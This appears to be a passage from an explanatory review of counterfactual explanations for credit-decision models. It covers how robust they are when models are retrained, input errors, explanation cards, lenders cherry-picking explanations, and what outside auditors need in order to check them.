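A larger change isn't always safer. In a linear model, moving further past the threshold always helps, but a neural network's boundary can bend, so moving away from one part may bring the case closer to another. On the Taiwanese credit data, one method Black and colleagues tested made changes over three times as large as another's and failed three times as often (72% against 24%) when the model was retrained with new starting weights. Distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates on any dataset.

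Black and colleagues therefore start from an ordinary counterfactual and search nearby for an input where the network's output is high and changes slowly. On HELOC, this cut the failure rate with new starting weights from 61% to zero but raised the average size of the change to the input from 0.11 to 1.71. On the German credit data, failures fell from 56% to 6%, with changes about 39% larger.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that counterfactuals resembling the training data carried over better between models than those that changed the input as little as possible. They also proved that, for any one fixed model, the counterfactuals resembling the training data require larger changes to the input.

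Kostrzewa and Zięba compared several robust methods with two ordinary ones. RobX adds small random changes to a candidate and checks that the model's output stays high, moving the candidate towards a real approved case if it does not. BetaRCE trains 32 models on resampled data and looks for a candidate that most such models should accept. APΔS makes small random changes to the network's own weights and looks for a candidate that survives them. The results for two of the datasets were:

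| Method | Survived, breast cancer | Survived, HELOC | Size of change, HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest real case | 94.8% | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, moderate setting | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.367 |

On HELOC, the most dependable methods required changes two to three times as large as Wachter and colleagues' method did. The strict setting of RobX was barely more dependable than the moderate one and required considerably larger changes. APΔS was dependable on HELOC with relatively small changes but failed on the breast cancer data, so a lender would have to test it on its own model before relying on it.

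### What the guarantees cover

Some methods have a mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee covers only certain kinds of change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes guarantees against random variation in retraining, shifts in the population and bounded changes to a model's weights. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) gives a bound that depends on how much the model changes. These guarantees are useful if the lender knows how its next update will change the model.

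The guarantee APΔS gives for its counterfactuals covers small changes to a model's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after such changes, but only 11% did after the model was trained from new starting weights. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because retraining can produce very different weights even when the predictions are nearly the same. When Kostrzewa and Zięba widened the range of weights to match real retraining, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the few cases they tried.

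Another approach is to require one change that satisfies a whole list of models. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, proposes a method that works as follows:

1. Give every model on the list equal weight.
2. Find the change, within a fixed budget, that does best on the weighted models.
3. Shift weight towards the models that score this change worst.
4. Repeat, so that later changes have to satisfy the most demanding models.

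Jabbari also measured how much harder it is to satisfy many models than one. The test used the German credit data and 24 linear models of similar accuracy, and limited the total change to 2 standard deviations. For a single model, a change within this limit could reverse a refusal 92.5% of the time on average. For 64.4% of refused applicants, such a change existed for every model, though it could differ between models. A single change that worked for all 24 existed for 57.2%. Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% therefore came from applicants for whom no change within the limit worked for at least one model. Only 7.2% of applicants could satisfy each model separately but not all 24 with the same change. With a limit of 5 standard deviations, the method succeeded for 99.7%.

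A recommended change that works for every model on a known list can still fail on a new one. Jabbari drew 50 more linear models of similar accuracy. On the German data with a budget of 5, 99% of the recommended changes worked for all 50. On another credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, every recommended change worked for the 24 original models, but none worked for all 50 new ones. An older method that guards against a whole region of similar models reached 99% on Give Me Some Credit but only 27% on the German data.

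The lender still has to decide how much extra effort to ask of applicants. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reduces this decision to one adjustable setting, the minimum average probability of approval across a group of models. More simply, the lender could promise to judge returning applicants by the old model for a stated period. The applicant would then need only 62.5, and the lender would bear the risk of updating the model.

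### Nearly identical applicants

Explanations can also differ sharply between people whose forms are almost the same. Suppose a lender approves loans of up to 10 and, under a separate scheme, loans of 20 or more, but nothing in between. If applicants are told the nearest amount that would have been approved, someone who asks for 14.9 is told 10, while someone who asks for 15.1 is told 20. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) points out that any method that returns a single counterfactual will have this problem when a case lies between two boundaries. Giving both applicants both options would remove the difference.

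*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) calls unstable explanations unfair to individuals if they recommend a much harder action to one person than to another, similar person. It proposes using plausible counterfactuals instead of the closest ones to reduce the problem.

Direct effects are steadier because computing them involves no search that could switch from one answer to another. Suppose a model's score never changes by more than one point per thousand of savings. If two applicants' forms are identical except that their savings differ by a hundred, their scores differ by at most 0.1 points both before and after the same raise, so the effect of the raise differs by at most 0.2 points. Decision trees have no such limit because their scores can jump.

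### Errors and gaps in the form

If the lender records savings of 25 but the applicant really has 23, the required income is 65.5 instead of 62.5. In this formula, each thousand of error in savings shifts the required income by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 thousand. The direct effect of +8 doesn't change, because savings contribute the same amount to both scores.

A blank entry can cause the same problem. Suppose the savings box is empty and the lender's software fills in the average of 30. The software then reports that an income of 55 would be enough, since 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 30 = 40. With the applicant's real savings of 25, the score is only 37. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) therefore checks separately whether the altered form gets the desired decision and whether the recommended change would work on the person's true values. The advice in this example passes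 only the first check.

People may also miss the target slightly. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) describes methods that cap the probability that small random errors in the altered values will make the advice fail. If the applicant aims for 62.5 and is as likely to fall short as to exceed it, the advice fails half the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, a 5% cap requires aiming for about 65.8. Liao and colleagues instead require the decision to hold for every error up to a chosen size, so an applicant allowing for errors of up to 2 would aim for 64.5.

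*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that lenders state how much can change before their advice stops working. In its example, a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account learns that she needs $14,000 to be approved. She plans to save $5,000 a year, which assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She probably also assumes that having more than $14,000 won't hurt her chances. Either assumption might be false for a complicated model, and she has no way to find out.

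They prove that a counterfactual provides no information, in the sense discussed earlier, about the model's other decisions unless it comes with a region where it holds. The region can surround the altered form, where the model still approves, or the original form, where the same change works for similar people. On their sample card, the advice to a refused applicant is to build up savings of 100 Deutsche marks. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job or more dependants may change the decision.

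Such a card is much better than a bare figure, and a lender can produce it only by examining its model closely. But the region applies to only one version of the model. A card could correctly state that our applicant would be approved with any income of at least 62.5 and savings of at least 25, and the retrained model would still refuse them at 38.1. The card should therefore also state which version of the model it covers and when it expires.

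### Who picks the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in a model with a colleague who explains its predictions, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a decision to an applicant who suspects discrimination and may use the explanation against it. On the German credit data, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person, with no principled way to choose among them. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, and each choice may be reasonable by itself. Developers can also build models that make standard explanations misleading.

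Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a lender who says he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. He tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that being a man would have been enough by itself. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best available under the rule that actually governed the choice.

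It is hard to check whether a lender chooses explanations the way it claims to, even when it shares its code. In one test, the lender claimed to prefer the fewest changes but secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked ten cases found nothing wrong, though eight of the first 100 cases revealed the deception. Many explanations change the same number of features, so the lender could usually find one that ranked equally well and didn't mention those attributes. Ties are rarer when the lender claims to minimise distance, and ten cases were then enough to detect the deception.

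Quality measures don't reveal the selection either. Hinns and colleagues ran a partly random search 100 times with all features allowed and 100 times with the sensitive ones excluded. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average. By this measure, a lender that hides the role of sex may appear to give better explanations than one that doesn't.

The lender has much less freedom if the applicant chooses the question. The question "What would my score have been with an income of 60 and everything else the same?" has one answer, 39. The applicant could ask the same about the recorded sex or the postcode. Whoever asks still has to know which questions are worth asking, which is a good reason to let an independent examiner ask them.

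### What an outside checker needs

A checker needs at least query access, meaning the ability to submit forms of their choosing and see the outputs. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. That is sound advice for finding discrimination, but an examiner handling an individual complaint also has to check the statement the applicant received, since the applicant may have acted on it.

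That requires the version of the model that made the decision. An examiner who tested the claim about 62.5 on the updated model would get 38.1 and might wrongly conclude that the lender had lied. The examiner also needs a record of how the lender produced the explanation:

- the feature values that the model actually received, including any that the software filled in
- the reference values or comparison data
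- the features that the search could change, and within what limits
- the distance measure, the rule for ranking explanations and the rule for breaking ties
- the software settings and the random seeds, which make it possible to repeat a random search exactly

Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the seeds and other search rules in advance, ideally through industry-wide standards. Otherwise a lender could run many searches, keep the explanation it prefers and truthfully report the settings that produced it. Anyone who repeated that search would get the same explanation, but could not tell whether the lender had discarded others.

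With query access alone, an auditor also can't be sure that the answers come from the right model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of small classifiers. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting a company that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. For estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions, that access helped less than extra queries and computing power.

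*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) proposes digitally signed records of decisions, kept in a log that shows if anyone alters them later. Such a log could prove which model version and form produced the applicant's score of 31, but not that the lender entered the right savings, so the applicant still needs to see the form.
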